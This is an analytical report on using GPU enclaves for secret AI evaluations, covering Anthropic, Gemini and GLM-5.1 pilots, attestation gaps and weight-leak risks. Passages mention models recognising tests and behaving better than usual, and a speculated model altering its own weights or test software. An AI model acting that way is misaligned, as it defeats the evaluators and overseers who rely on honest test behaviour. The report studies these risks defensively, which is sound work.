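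Earlier work at OpenMined had pointed to the same difficulty. In *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer describes interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics. Collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked, because the parties did not know how the policies would be enforced and could not interpret the security guarantees. The designer's prototypes included a screen where each party votes on a proposed computation, and a simplified view of the computation's progress for people who don't read code. The designer says these ideas later informed the 2024 test.

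The participants also found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. On the call, they compared it with the padlock that a web browser displays for a secure connection, which lets people use a website without reading its certificates. They wanted something as simple for a result from an enclave.

The timing is hard to generalise from because it comes from one run of a very small evaluation, in which GPT-2 answered five questions. If the same approval had preceded a ten-hour run on a large model, it would have taken up about 4 per cent of the total time instead of 96. The reviewers also had no secrets to protect. A company sending its most valuable weights to an enclave would want its security staff to read every line of the evaluation code, including imported packages, which could take days.

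The figure also leaves out what happened before the call. Trask and colleagues planned to assess how far the parties trusted the system, how much time and effort it took, and how long each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part. They give a number only for time and effort. Getting permission may well take the longest in practice. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) looks back on the pilot and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost.

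### What each side could see

The enclave kept two of the four relevant items from the other party.

| Item | Supplied by | Visible to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anthropic | No |
| Model architecture | Anthropic | Yes |
| Biology questions and answers | AI Safety Institute | No |
| Evaluation code | AI Safety Institute | Yes |

The architecture is the model's internal design, such as the number and type of its layers. Developers treat it as a trade secret, and OpenAI left it out of its technical report on GPT-4. Secrecy didn't matter for GPT-2, because its architecture is public. Trask and colleagues say a realistic evaluation would have to hide at least parts of the architecture. They proposed a method in which the researcher's code refers to parts of the model without revealing how those parts work.

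Anthropic had to read the evaluation code before approving it. Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to explain why an evaluator might object to this. Volkswagen knew the official test procedure in detail, so its software could recognise the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and run the emission controls properly only then. An AI developer that knows how an evaluator will score a model could likewise tune the model to that measure, even without seeing any of the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues later proposed letting each side black out parts of its code. Software would check that the hidden parts call only approved functions, which cannot send data out.

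The Institute also had to rely on Anthropic to say which model it was testing. An input policy can tie the code to one asset on Anthropic's Datasite, but it can't show that this asset is the model Anthropic offers to the public. Trask and colleagues don't describe the Institute comparing the weights with a recorded hash, a check that users make in the Cambridge protocol. Beers and Toner list protection against replacing an audited model with an unaudited one as a possible feature of future versions.

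Bucknall and colleagues regard the test as an early proof of concept with significant limitations. They object that the architecture was visible and that the test covered only benchmarking, in which a model answers set questions and the evaluator scores the answers. Evaluators have more powerful methods when they can also examine a model's internal calculations. PySyft accepts any Python code, so it did not rule out such methods, but the pilot did not try them.

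The veto raises a governance problem that better software won't solve. It protects a developer from code that would steal its weights, but it also lets the developer refuse questions whose answers might embarrass it. Beers and Toner point out that model owners had this veto in every use of OpenMined's system up to then, and suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research.

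### Scale, leaks and cheating

The evaluation needed only one GPU. According to Microsoft, its confidential H100 machines each have a single GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory, so the uncompressed 140-gigabyte model in the earlier example would not fit. In *General Availability*, Microsoft's announcement of these machines, Hande (2024) recommends them for small and medium-sized models, such as GPT-2. Larger models need several GPUs, and Trask and colleagues leave open how a group of enclaves would schedule a large evaluation, report its progress and divide the bill between the parties.

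Using more GPUs would also create a new way for secrets to leak. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange data. Even if they encrypt all of it, someone monitoring the connections can record the timing and size of each message, which depend partly on how the developer has divided up the model. Trask and colleagues warn that these timings could reveal proprietary information and say that researchers must address this before enclaves can handle larger systems.

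Within these limits, the test showed that a government institute and an AI company can jointly approve a fixed computation, run it in a GPU enclave neither of them owns and deliver the result only to the agreed recipient. Both parties cooperated throughout. The Institute did not hide a command in its code to see whether Anthropic's reviewers would find it, and Anthropic did not send a different model from the one it had promised. Trask and colleagues don't report a trial in which someone altered the enclave's software to check that the verifiers would reject it, although this would not have required a physical attack. They also write that one of the parties could host the enclave on its own infrastructure. That party would then own the chip and have a motive and an opportunity to tamper with it that Microsoft did not have in 2024.

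OpenMined later assessed the test in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, its 2026 announcement of an evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini. It wrote that the earlier test had provided useful feedback on missing features but had not reached the central milestone of having two organisations entrust an enclave with assets they actually needed to keep secret.

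## Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a pilot in which outside evaluators had tested one of Google's proprietary models inside a GPU enclave, using questions they wanted to keep from Google. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) use "double-blind" to mean that Google cannot see the questions and the evaluators cannot see the weights. In medicine, the term instead means that neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the treatment.

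The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller, cheaper models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Both used PySyft, the OpenMined software from the 2024 test, to submit and approve code.

AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that AVERI aims to help set standards for AI audits and doesn't perform audits itself, although its staff did judge Gemini's answers in the pilot.

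The main account of the pilot is *Double Blind Evals*, a joint technical report written by the participants. Half of its 30 authors list Google, the company under evaluation, as an affiliation, and the lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined also thanks Google for early funding of PySyft.

### Why the questions had to stay secret

If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, its score is a poor measure of how it handles new ones. This problem, called contamination, appears to be common. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of it. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

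If a model's weights are openly available, an evaluator can avoid the problem by downloading them and testing the model on its own machines. With a proprietary model, the evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the prompts. Trask and colleagues argue that prompts could still end up in later training data by accident. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

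AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark designed to elicit harmful answers from a model. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. Private prompts become less secret each time someone sends them to a developer's servers, and MLCommons (2026) also keeps reserve sets to replace them. The pilot used reserve prompts that no model had processed, covering areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were meant to elicit content harmful in the Singaporean context, but the technical report gives no further detail.

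Before the reserve prompts reached any enclave, their secrecy depended on MLCommons. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google, Google DeepMind and AVERI among the collaborators in its AI risk working group. MLCommons' working groups wrote the hazard definitions and the criteria for a bad answer, so Google may have known how AVERI would judge the answers. Data providers wrote the prompts under non-disclosure terms. According to Trask and colleagues, MLCommons did not share these prompts "broadly" with members of the groups, which does not rule out that some members saw them.

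### Seven steps

The pilot ran on Google Cloud's Confidential Space, a service that runs a packaged program inside a confidential virtual machine. The machine had an Intel processor using TDX and one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues set out the following procedure for a double-blind evaluation.

1. The developer gathers the weights and the inference code, which is the software that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and both sides confirm that they want to go ahead.

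2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off, but has no other privilege that the other party lacks.

3. Each party uses its own copy of the PySyft client to request the enclave's signed measurements.

4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock asset, as in 2024. They can skip this step when the model uses a standard interface.

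5. Each party uploads its real assets and its code. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.

6. Each party reads what the other has left visible and decides whether to approve it. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions.

7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

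Trask and colleagues justify the sixth step by reasoning that any secret program consists of smaller functions, and that the smallest, such as adding two arrays of numbers, contain no secrets. A reviewer who knows that hidden code uses only harmless basic functions doesn't need to know how the developer has combined them.

In the pilot, Google's own model server ran inside the enclave and received requests through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave as it started up. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then evaluated. OpenMined says Google could not see the answers either. This matters because a reader can often guess the question from the answer.

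Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts either evaluator used, which party launched the enclave, or how long the runs took. They say the enclave causes a slowdown of less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, and they report no measurement of their own. The GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is probably no larger than that, unless Google stored the weights at lower precision or kept some of them outside the GPU.

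### What the evaluators could check

The procedure depends on both sides knowing what the enclave is running. Trask and colleagues set strict conditions for this in their general design, but acknowledge that the pilot did not meet all of them.

| Subject | General design | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Software below the application | Anyone can rebuild it from public source and get the same measurement | The operating system's source is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce Google's builds |
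| Attestation | Each party verifies the report itself, without relying on a central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |
| Hidden code | It calls only functions on the approved list | Gemini's code used proprietary functions, so the evaluators could not inspect or check all of it |

Outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system because the build process requires Google's private signing keys. Google publishes the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. An evaluator can therefore confirm that the enclave is running an official release, but cannot independently confirm that the release matches the public source code.

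Evaluators on this platform do not have to rely on Google for attestation. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed a version of Confidential Space that used Intel Trust Authority for remote attestation and Amazon's cloud to store the protected resources. It found no major vulnerabilities in the design or implementation. Trask and colleagues do not explain why the pilot used Google's services instead, but they acknowledge that this choice meant participants had to trust Google more, and they list it as a point for future work.

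The proprietary functions caused the largest gap. To pass the check in step 6, Gemini would have had to run entirely on components from open-source libraries. The team judged that rewriting it to do so was too much engineering for the pilot. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted the setup. Trask and colleagues don't say whether the Singaporean institute did too.

The published accounts also do not describe how the evaluators knew that the weights belonged to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google supplied the weights separately from the software that the measurements cover. The first lesson in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an account of an enclave audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, is never to trust data outside the measurement. A hash of the weights could have covered this gap, but the technical report mentions neither such a hash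 nor a value recorded for the public model to compare it with. Based on the published evidence, the evaluators had to rely on Google's statement of which model they were testing.

The evaluators could have roughly checked for themselves whether the enclave ran the same model as Google's public service by sending both the same harmless prompts. With randomness switched off, the same weights should give nearly the same answers. However, the public service may add filters or standing instructions that the enclave lacks, and a slightly altered model might differ only on the harmful prompts that the evaluators wanted to keep secret.

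Trask and colleagues also don't describe a signed record that ties a score to the model's hash, as the one in the Cambridge protocol does. Even if the evaluators had published a score, the public could not have linked it to the Gemini model that Google was serving.

In the technical report, Trask and colleagues also speculate about testing highly capable models that might try to alter their own weights or the test software. They suggest that such a change would make the enclave's hash stop matching the attestation, and the machine would halt. The mechanism they describe would not do this by itself, because it measures each layer of software when that layer loads. A program that changes in memory afterwards keeps its original measurement unless something measures it again.

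### Google's several roles

In Trask and colleagues' threat model, a cloud company could break the enclave's guarantees only by colluding with the hardware maker, so a user who thinks this unlikely can trust the enclave. They add that the guarantees also fail if the secrets in the chip leak or if the maker mishandles the keys it uses to certify them.

Microsoft ran the cloud in the 2024 test and had no stake in the model or the questions. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators had to hide their prompts from the company whose machine processed them. Google also produced the operating system, wrote the inference code and ran the services that verified the attestation.

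These roles weaken the collusion argument, because gaps in the pilot gave Google ways to read the prompts without help from Intel or Nvidia. The hidden inference code processed every prompt in readable form and could have contained an instruction to send a copy elsewhere. The Unix sockets would not have prevented this by themselves, since a program that receives requests through a local socket can still open a network connection. The technical report doesn't describe the model server's network access. Google could also have released an operating system that differed from its public source, or signed a token attesting to software that was not running.

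There is no evidence that Google did any of these things, and it had little reason to. A leak would have embarrassed the company badly, and it would have gained only a set of prompts for a pilot whose scores nobody published. The incentives could be stronger in the highly sensitive evaluations for which Isaac and colleagues say the method will be particularly important, such as cybersecurity tests and those run by government bodies. A government testing whether a model can attack its networks may have questions that reveal where those networks are weak.

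The arrangement was much safer for Google. Its weights stayed on its own cloud, where Trask and colleagues say developers want to keep them. If an evaluator launched the enclave, the enclave also had to protect the weights from that evaluator's account, but the evaluator still had no access to the hardware. An ordinary programming interface would have hidden the weights from the evaluators just as well, so the pilot's addition to ordinary testing was the secrecy of the prompts, which depended on Google's machines and services.

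ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, advises against relying on an enclave in this way. In a position paper on confidential computing, it says users should avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust, and encourages them to use the technology as extra protection on dedicated hardware. An AI evaluator that followed this advice would run the test on its own machines or those of someone it trusted. The developer would then have to send its weights to a machine outside its control, and would face the same problem the evaluators did in the Gemini pilot.

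One compromise would be to use a cloud company that neither side suspects, as in 2024. Trask and colleagues don't discuss whether Google would have sent Gemini's weights to a competitor's data centre, which would have been a much harder test of its confidence in enclaves.

### Relying on the enclave and testing it

Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts. They infer this from the enclave's design, and none of the participants reports trying to disprove it. AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute trusted the system enough to use it with unreleased prompts. This is useful evidence about whether organisations will accept such an arrangement, which the 2024 test could not provide. But a successful run would have looked the same to the evaluators whether or not somebody had copied the prompts.

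The outside security firms NCC Group and CENSUS have examined parts of the platform. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* covers early versions of the same family of Google machines, with TDX and H100 GPUs. CENSUS confirmed that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended. It also found that the virtual machine's start-up firmware was measured but its source code was unavailable, and that vendor-managed interfaces added to what users had to trust. Both reviews concern the underlying platform, to which the pilot added PySyft and Google's closed model server.

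The participants could have tested several defences without touching the hardware. AVERI could have asked OpenMined to launch an altered version of the enclave software, to see whether the evaluator's client would still send it prompts. Google could have hidden a harmless function in its inference code that tried to contact an outside server. A team of Google engineers with administrator rights could have spent a week trying to recover a set of dummy prompts. These tests would not cover physical attacks, which Google, as the chip owner, would be in the best position to carry out.

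MLCommons could also look for a leak afterwards by testing a later Gemini model on the reserve prompts from the pilot and on similar prompts that MLCommons has never used. A much better score on the reserve prompts would suggest that they had entered the model's training data. The comparison would need many prompts. With 200 in each group and a model that answers 10 per cent of them badly, the difference between the groups has a standard error of three percentage points, so a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance. Such a gap would not rule out a leak, and even equal scores would not show that nobody had read the prompts.

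### The claim to be first

The participants describe the pilot's novelty differently. Isaac and colleagues call it the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. Trask and colleagues believe it is the first use of enclaves to protect both one organisation's weights for such a model and another's closed benchmark. OpenMined goes further, saying that in every previous AI evaluation, one side had to risk exposing its secrets.

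The method already existed. *TRUCE*, published in 2024, describes a complete system for private benchmarking. One version uses confidential computing to keep both the weights and the test data secret, and the paper reports that this version adds negligible computing overhead. The Cambridge team built its prototype in 2025. Trask and colleagues mention an earlier project in which MLCommons evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Confidential Space. In June 2026 the startup Tinfoil (2026) was promoting "Verifiable Clean Rooms" for AI evaluations by parties that do not trust each other.

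The Gemini pilot used a company's proprietary language model and prompts that their owners had never released, while the Cambridge prototype and the 2024 test used public models and public questions. None of the other work mentioned here combined a proprietary language model with unreleased prompts, so the technical report's narrower claim to be first is probably right. OpenMined's claim is too broad because it covers every AI evaluation, and the medical project had already used an enclave to protect a model during evaluation.

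"Frontier-class" is a generous description of the model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, 13 months before the announcement, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that a successor in the same line of small models was available by March 2026. The weights were still a trade secret, but losing them would have harmed Google much less than losing those of its best current model.

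### A secret test is not necessarily a good one

Using an enclave to hide a benchmark's prompts from a developer doesn't ensure that the prompts measure the right thing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from AILuminate. Several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards, a weakness that keeping the original prompts secret would not have revealed.

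Developers can also improve a score without seeing the questions. To motivate their work, Trask and colleagues cite an example from Singh and colleagues (2025), in which a leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published only the best result. The enclave would not have prevented this, since a developer could also submit 27 versions to a double-blind evaluation. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* adds that developers can fit their models to a hidden test by submitting to it repeatedly. An evaluator has to prevent this by limiting attempts and deciding how much to tell the developer about each result.

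Outsiders can't read the prompts in a secret test, so they need to know how the evaluator chose them and marked the answers. AILuminate normally uses a set of AI models trained to assess responses. In the pilot, AVERI's staff evaluated the outputs, but the technical report doesn't specify whether they also used those models, how many people judged each answer or how often the judges agreed. It gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and refers to the criteria for version 1.4 in another. Even a published score might not have been comparable with AILuminate's existing ratings.

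Isaac and colleagues direct readers to the technical report for the pilot's "methodology and findings", but the report has no results on how Gemini behaved with either set of prompts. MINT Research confirms that no score was published. Singapore's institute belongs to an international network of government evaluators that has published advice on reporting. One contribution from Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. By that standard, the pilot has reported a method for evaluating Gemini but not yet an evaluation.

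## Pour Demain's test of access to model internals

In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators could judge the model only by its answers. Pour Demain, a nonprofit think tank in Brussels, wants outside evaluators to also examine the calculations behind them, without receiving the model's weights. In 2026 it tested tools for this on GLM-5.1, a language model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave spanning eight GPUs.

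The enclave ran on a commercial product from Tinfoil, the startup that promotes "Verifiable Clean Rooms". McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) reported the results on Tinfoil's website in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) lists the project among the speed measurements that Tinfoil made with its partners, so the company that sells the platform helped to measure its performance.

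### Why answers may not be enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its architecture and its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a prompt. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each prompt. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get more.

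One reason to give evaluators access to a model's internals is that the model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. It sometimes states this suspicion in its visible reasoning, where an evaluator can read it, but not always. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with both cases. It cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that used steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs.

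Another reason is that a developer may not have fully removed dangerous knowledge. If a model trained not to answer questions about making a pathogen fails every such question, it may have lost the knowledge or merely learned not to show it. An evaluator with access to the model's activations could train a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish true statements about the pathogen from false ones. If the probe succeeded on new statements, that would suggest the model still held some of the knowledge.

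Pour Demain became interested in the problem through European law. OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* describes an earlier brief in which the think tank called black-box testing insufficient for evaluations under the EU AI Act and cited the 2024 enclave test as a possible solution. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not define the word. They propose three levels of access and link the deepest to privacy-preserving tools. Co-author Alejandro Tlaie Boria carried out Pour Demain's research on such tools. According to OpenMined, he has led its work on AI audits since September 2026.

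### Instruments in place of weights

In Pour Demain's design, the developer loads its weights into the enclave and the auditor supplies the test questions and code. The auditor's code cannot read the weights directly and can use only a limited set of instruments. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Instrument | What it does | What an auditor might use it for |
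|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Copies out the numbers that a layer computes | Training a probe to detect whether the model treats a prompt as a test |
| Representation steering | Changes those numbers during a run | Suppressing the signs of test recognition to see whether behaviour gets worse |
| Expert-routing analysis | Records which of the model's specialised parts process each token | Checking whether hazardous questions use a part that ordinary ones do not |
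| Input gradients | Calculates how a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the result | Finding the words that cause a refusal |

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, lists no authors but describes a very similar design. It calls the set of instruments an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" and proposes standardizing it so that an auditor could use the same commands on models from different developers. A "governed egress pipeline" would check everything before it left the enclave. The abstract calls the arrangement "de facto glass-box" because the auditor could run many white-box analyses without possessing the weights.

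McCann-Sayles and Verma claim that this arrangement assures auditors they are testing the correct weights. That assurance requires a hash of the weights and a trusted value to compare it with. For GLM-5.1, anyone can compute the trusted value from the public file.

The abstract also proposes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, so that a developer who rejects one might accept another. It does not describe them individually, but the 2024 and Gemini pilots suggest that it matters a lot whether the developer, the auditor or a neutral cloud company owns the machine.

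Access to internals gives an auditor who owns the machine another way to cheat. On Hopper chips, the protected mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, so an owner who tapped them might obtain the activations that the pipeline was supposed to withhold.

### GLM-5.1 on eight GPUs

GLM-5.1 is far larger than the models in the earlier pilots. Fixstars' *Optimizing Inference Performance for the Open-Weight LLM GLM-5.1* (2026) gives its size as 754 billion parameters, slightly above Tinfoil's figure. The model is part of a series from Z.ai, a Beijing company. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, says Z.ai was the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Anyone can download GLM-5.1's weights, so the enclave was not protecting a real secret.

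The eight GPUs were Nvidia H200s, which have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. At 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5.1 would need nearly 1,500 gigabytes. The team therefore probably used a version compressed to 8 bits or fewer, though McCann-Sayles and Verma do not say so. An auditor would need to know whether the model was compressed, because compression changes both its activations and its answers.

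Pour Demain read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute that took part in the 2024 test. The tool extends vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. According to *vLLM-Lens*, researchers had commonly generated a model's answers in vLLM and then switched to slower software to study its internals. The tool does both in one program and works on models that, like GLM-5.1, have to be split across several GPUs.

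The protected mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33.4 per cent with vllm-lens attached. Both figures compare the same software with the protection on and off. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for three set-ups, one of which disables vLLM's CUDA Graphs feature without attaching vllm-lens.

| Set-up | Protection off | Protection on | Reported slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
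|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| vLLM with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The slowdown is the added time divided by the time without protection. In the first row, the protected mode adds 0.049 seconds to 0.445, or 11.0 per cent. It adds 0.525 seconds to 1.589 in the second row, or 33.0 per cent, and 0.601 seconds to 1.567 in the third, or 38.4 per cent. Each result differs from the reported one by 0.1 percentage points, presumably because the published timings are rounded.

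These timings almost certainly come from an unnamed model, not GLM-5.1. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that GLM-5.1 slowed by 33 to 38 per cent, but their table gives separate figures for that model in brackets, so the 38 per cent must belong to the unnamed model. That model may be smaller, since small models tend to lose more speed in the protected mode.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also don't say what the model did in those 0.445 seconds, or how often the team repeated each run. The unprotected model ran slightly faster with the tool (1.567 seconds) than without it (1.589 seconds), even though the tool adds work. This is probably random variation, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

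### Where the time goes

To run a language model on a GPU, the processor sends the GPU a stream of instructions, such as to multiply two particular arrays. Generating one token takes hundreds of them. In the protected mode, each instruction passes through the encrypted channel between processor and GPU. Verma and Drean found that on Hopper chips, sending an instruction takes about twice as long as usual, and sending one and waiting for the result takes about 2.6 times as long. The calculations themselves run at almost full speed, because data inside the GPU's own memory is not encrypted.

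CUDA Graphs normally keep this overhead low. vLLM records the whole sequence of instructions for a token once and stores the recording on the GPU. It then replays the recording for each new token, so the processor sends one command instead of hundreds.

The tool cannot work with these recordings. It attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that run on the processor and copy out the activations as each layer finishes. A replay takes place entirely on the GPU without running the Python code, so vllm-lens disables CUDA Graphs and has the processor send every instruction separately, which is called eager mode.

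The timings support this explanation. The protected mode adds 0.049 seconds with CUDA Graphs and 0.525 seconds without them, nearly 11 times as much, even though the model does essentially the same arithmetic in these first two set-ups. If the protected mode slowed the arithmetic, it would add about the same time to each. Eager mode alone produces a slowdown of 33.1 per cent, and attaching the tool raises this by only about five percentage points. Nvidia gives a similar account for its newer Blackwell chips, on which the overhead of sending instructions securely slows small pieces of work the most.

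The percentages leave out the largest slowdown, which comes from vllm-lens itself. Compared with ordinary use, the unnamed model took about 3.5 times as long with vllm-lens and no protection (1.567 seconds against 0.445), and 4.9 times as long with both. An auditor with a fixed budget of GPU-hours would want to use vllm-lens only on prompts where the internals matter and run the rest with CUDA Graphs on.

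Better software could recover some of this time. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using eager mode only for the layers that the auditor wants to examine and replaying recordings for the others, but they leave this for future work. This would save the most time when the auditor needed only a few layers.

Exporting more data could worsen the slowdown. Activations leave the GPU through the same encrypted channel, and Verma and Drean found that the usual fast method of transferring data from processor to GPU kept only about 18 per cent of its speed on Hopper. They also found that even a tiny transfer from GPU to processor can make the processor wait when it would normally prepare the next token. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not say how many layers the hooks copied, so an audit that recorded every layer might be slower than their test.

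Their estimate of the protected mode's usual overhead, 5 to 7 per cent, may also be low. It is in line with the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, but two weeks later Verma and Drean advised customers to plan for about 14 per cent on a heavily used Hopper system. Neither overhead would make a safety evaluation too expensive to run.

The abstract on the ICML website calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready" but says the instruments still have to be built and validated. The experiment gives some support to the first claim, since a very large model and an existing research tool both ran in the protected mode at a tolerable speed. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems "substantial". It lists remaining work on checking attestations, managing keys and monitoring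 a system that its operators cannot see into. A one-off evaluation needs less of this work than a service with millions of users, so "production-ready" may be fair for the small pilot facility that the abstract recommends as the next step.

### How much an auditor could take away

An enclave can reveal a model's weights even if the weights file never leaves it. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights, called a matrix. Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs. If the inputs (1, 0) give the outputs (3, 5), and the inputs (0, 1) give (2, 7), the auditor knows that the four weights are 3, 5, 2 and 7.

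The same method works on a real matrix. For a matrix with 6,000 inputs, the auditor needs 6,000 sufficiently different examples of its inputs and outputs. About ten pages of text could provide them. Rounding in the activations would make the answer approximate. Steering makes the task easier because the auditor can choose some of the inputs.

The interface therefore shouldn't let an auditor see both the exact input and the exact output of the same matrix. It could release only the output of a whole layer, which combines several matrices with other operations that are harder to reverse. That would prevent the simple calculation above, but an auditor could still train a copy of the model to reproduce each layer's output. Activations are much more useful for this than the text of the model's answers.

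The amount of data can be very large. For a hypothetical model with 80 layers, each producing 6,000 16-bit numbers per token, a full record would take up 0.96 megabytes per token. After about 775,000 tokens, the length of a very long novel, the record would be as large as GLM-5.1's weights file at 8 bits per parameter.

A cap on the total data an auditor receives guarantees a limit on how much of the developer's weights the auditor can learn, however clever they are. An auditor who receives 4,000 bytes, enough for a thousand 32-bit scores, can learn at most 4,000 bytes' worth of the weights, or about one part in 186 million of a 744-gigabyte file. The cap has to cover all of an auditor's runs together, since otherwise the auditor could collect the weights piece by piece over many runs.

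Such a limit protects small secrets poorly, because a few bytes can reveal how many layers a model has or how its parts fit together. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may consider even the size of the weights highly sensitive. The pipeline therefore also has to check what kind of information is leaving.

An auditor could also hide information in permitted results. For example, the test code could report a score of 71.304962 per cent and use the last few digits to encode part of a weight. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a proposed device that monitors a computing cluster's traffic and processes outgoing data to remove the choices a sender could use to hide a message. In an audit, the pipeline could round each score to a whole percentage and release the scores in a fixed order. Each score would have 101 possible values and carry less than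 7 bits, so a thousand scores could hide at most about 830 bytes.

The strictest pipeline would keep all activations inside the enclave, where the auditor's code would train the probe and release only the probe's accuracy. This works well when the auditor knows in advance what to look for, but researchers who study a model's internals often have to explore the data before they can define a precise test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that scrutiny, security and efficiency can conflict in this way, but says meaningful scrutiny is possible with a limited loss of security.

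The two sides must also decide who operates the pipeline. If the developer's staff inspected each export, they could learn about the secret questions, because activations contain information about the prompt. They could also block embarrassing results. An automatic check inside the enclave would avoid both problems if the two sides agreed on its rules beforehand and attestation covered its code. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), an earlier paper from the same line of research, accordingly treats the privacy of outputs and the control of information flows as separate topics.

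The ICML abstract says that the pipeline "bounds extraction risk" but gives no figure for the bound. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls on Tinfoil's platform, but they do not report any attempt to bypass them. GLM-5.1 would be a good model for such an attempt because its weights are public. A team playing a dishonest auditor could try to reconstruct as many weights as possible using only the permitted instruments, and the organisers could compare the result with the published weights. Repeating the exercise with different limits would show a developer how much of its model each additional instrument puts at risk.

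## Commercial certificates for policy, chip identity and location

A regulator may want to know whether a company followed a rule, such as training only on permitted data or keeping its chips in a permitted country, whereas the evaluators in the pilots wanted to learn something about a model. EQTY Lab, a startup founded in 2022, sells software that issues certificates recording which rules a run followed. Nvidia offers a free service that checks the identity and firmware of a customer's GPUs, and reporters have described a related method for estimating which country a chip is in.

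EQTY Lab (2024) announced Verifiable Compute in December 2024, with supporting statements from Intel and Nvidia. The software runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, connected to an H100 or H200. EQTY called it the first hardware-based solution for governing and auditing AI workflows. That claim is doubtful, since a year earlier AIGovTool had used a hardware enclave to limit and stop the use of a model.

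### How EQTY makes a certificate

The process starts with a record of a computation's inputs and outputs. EQTY Lab's *Compute*, a documentation page for its software library, describes how a programmer marks a function in the code and the library then records hashes of the function, its declared inputs and its outputs. The output of one step can be the input of the next, so the records join into a "lineage graph" that an auditor can follow from a finished model back to its data. The library exports the graph as a file called a manifest.

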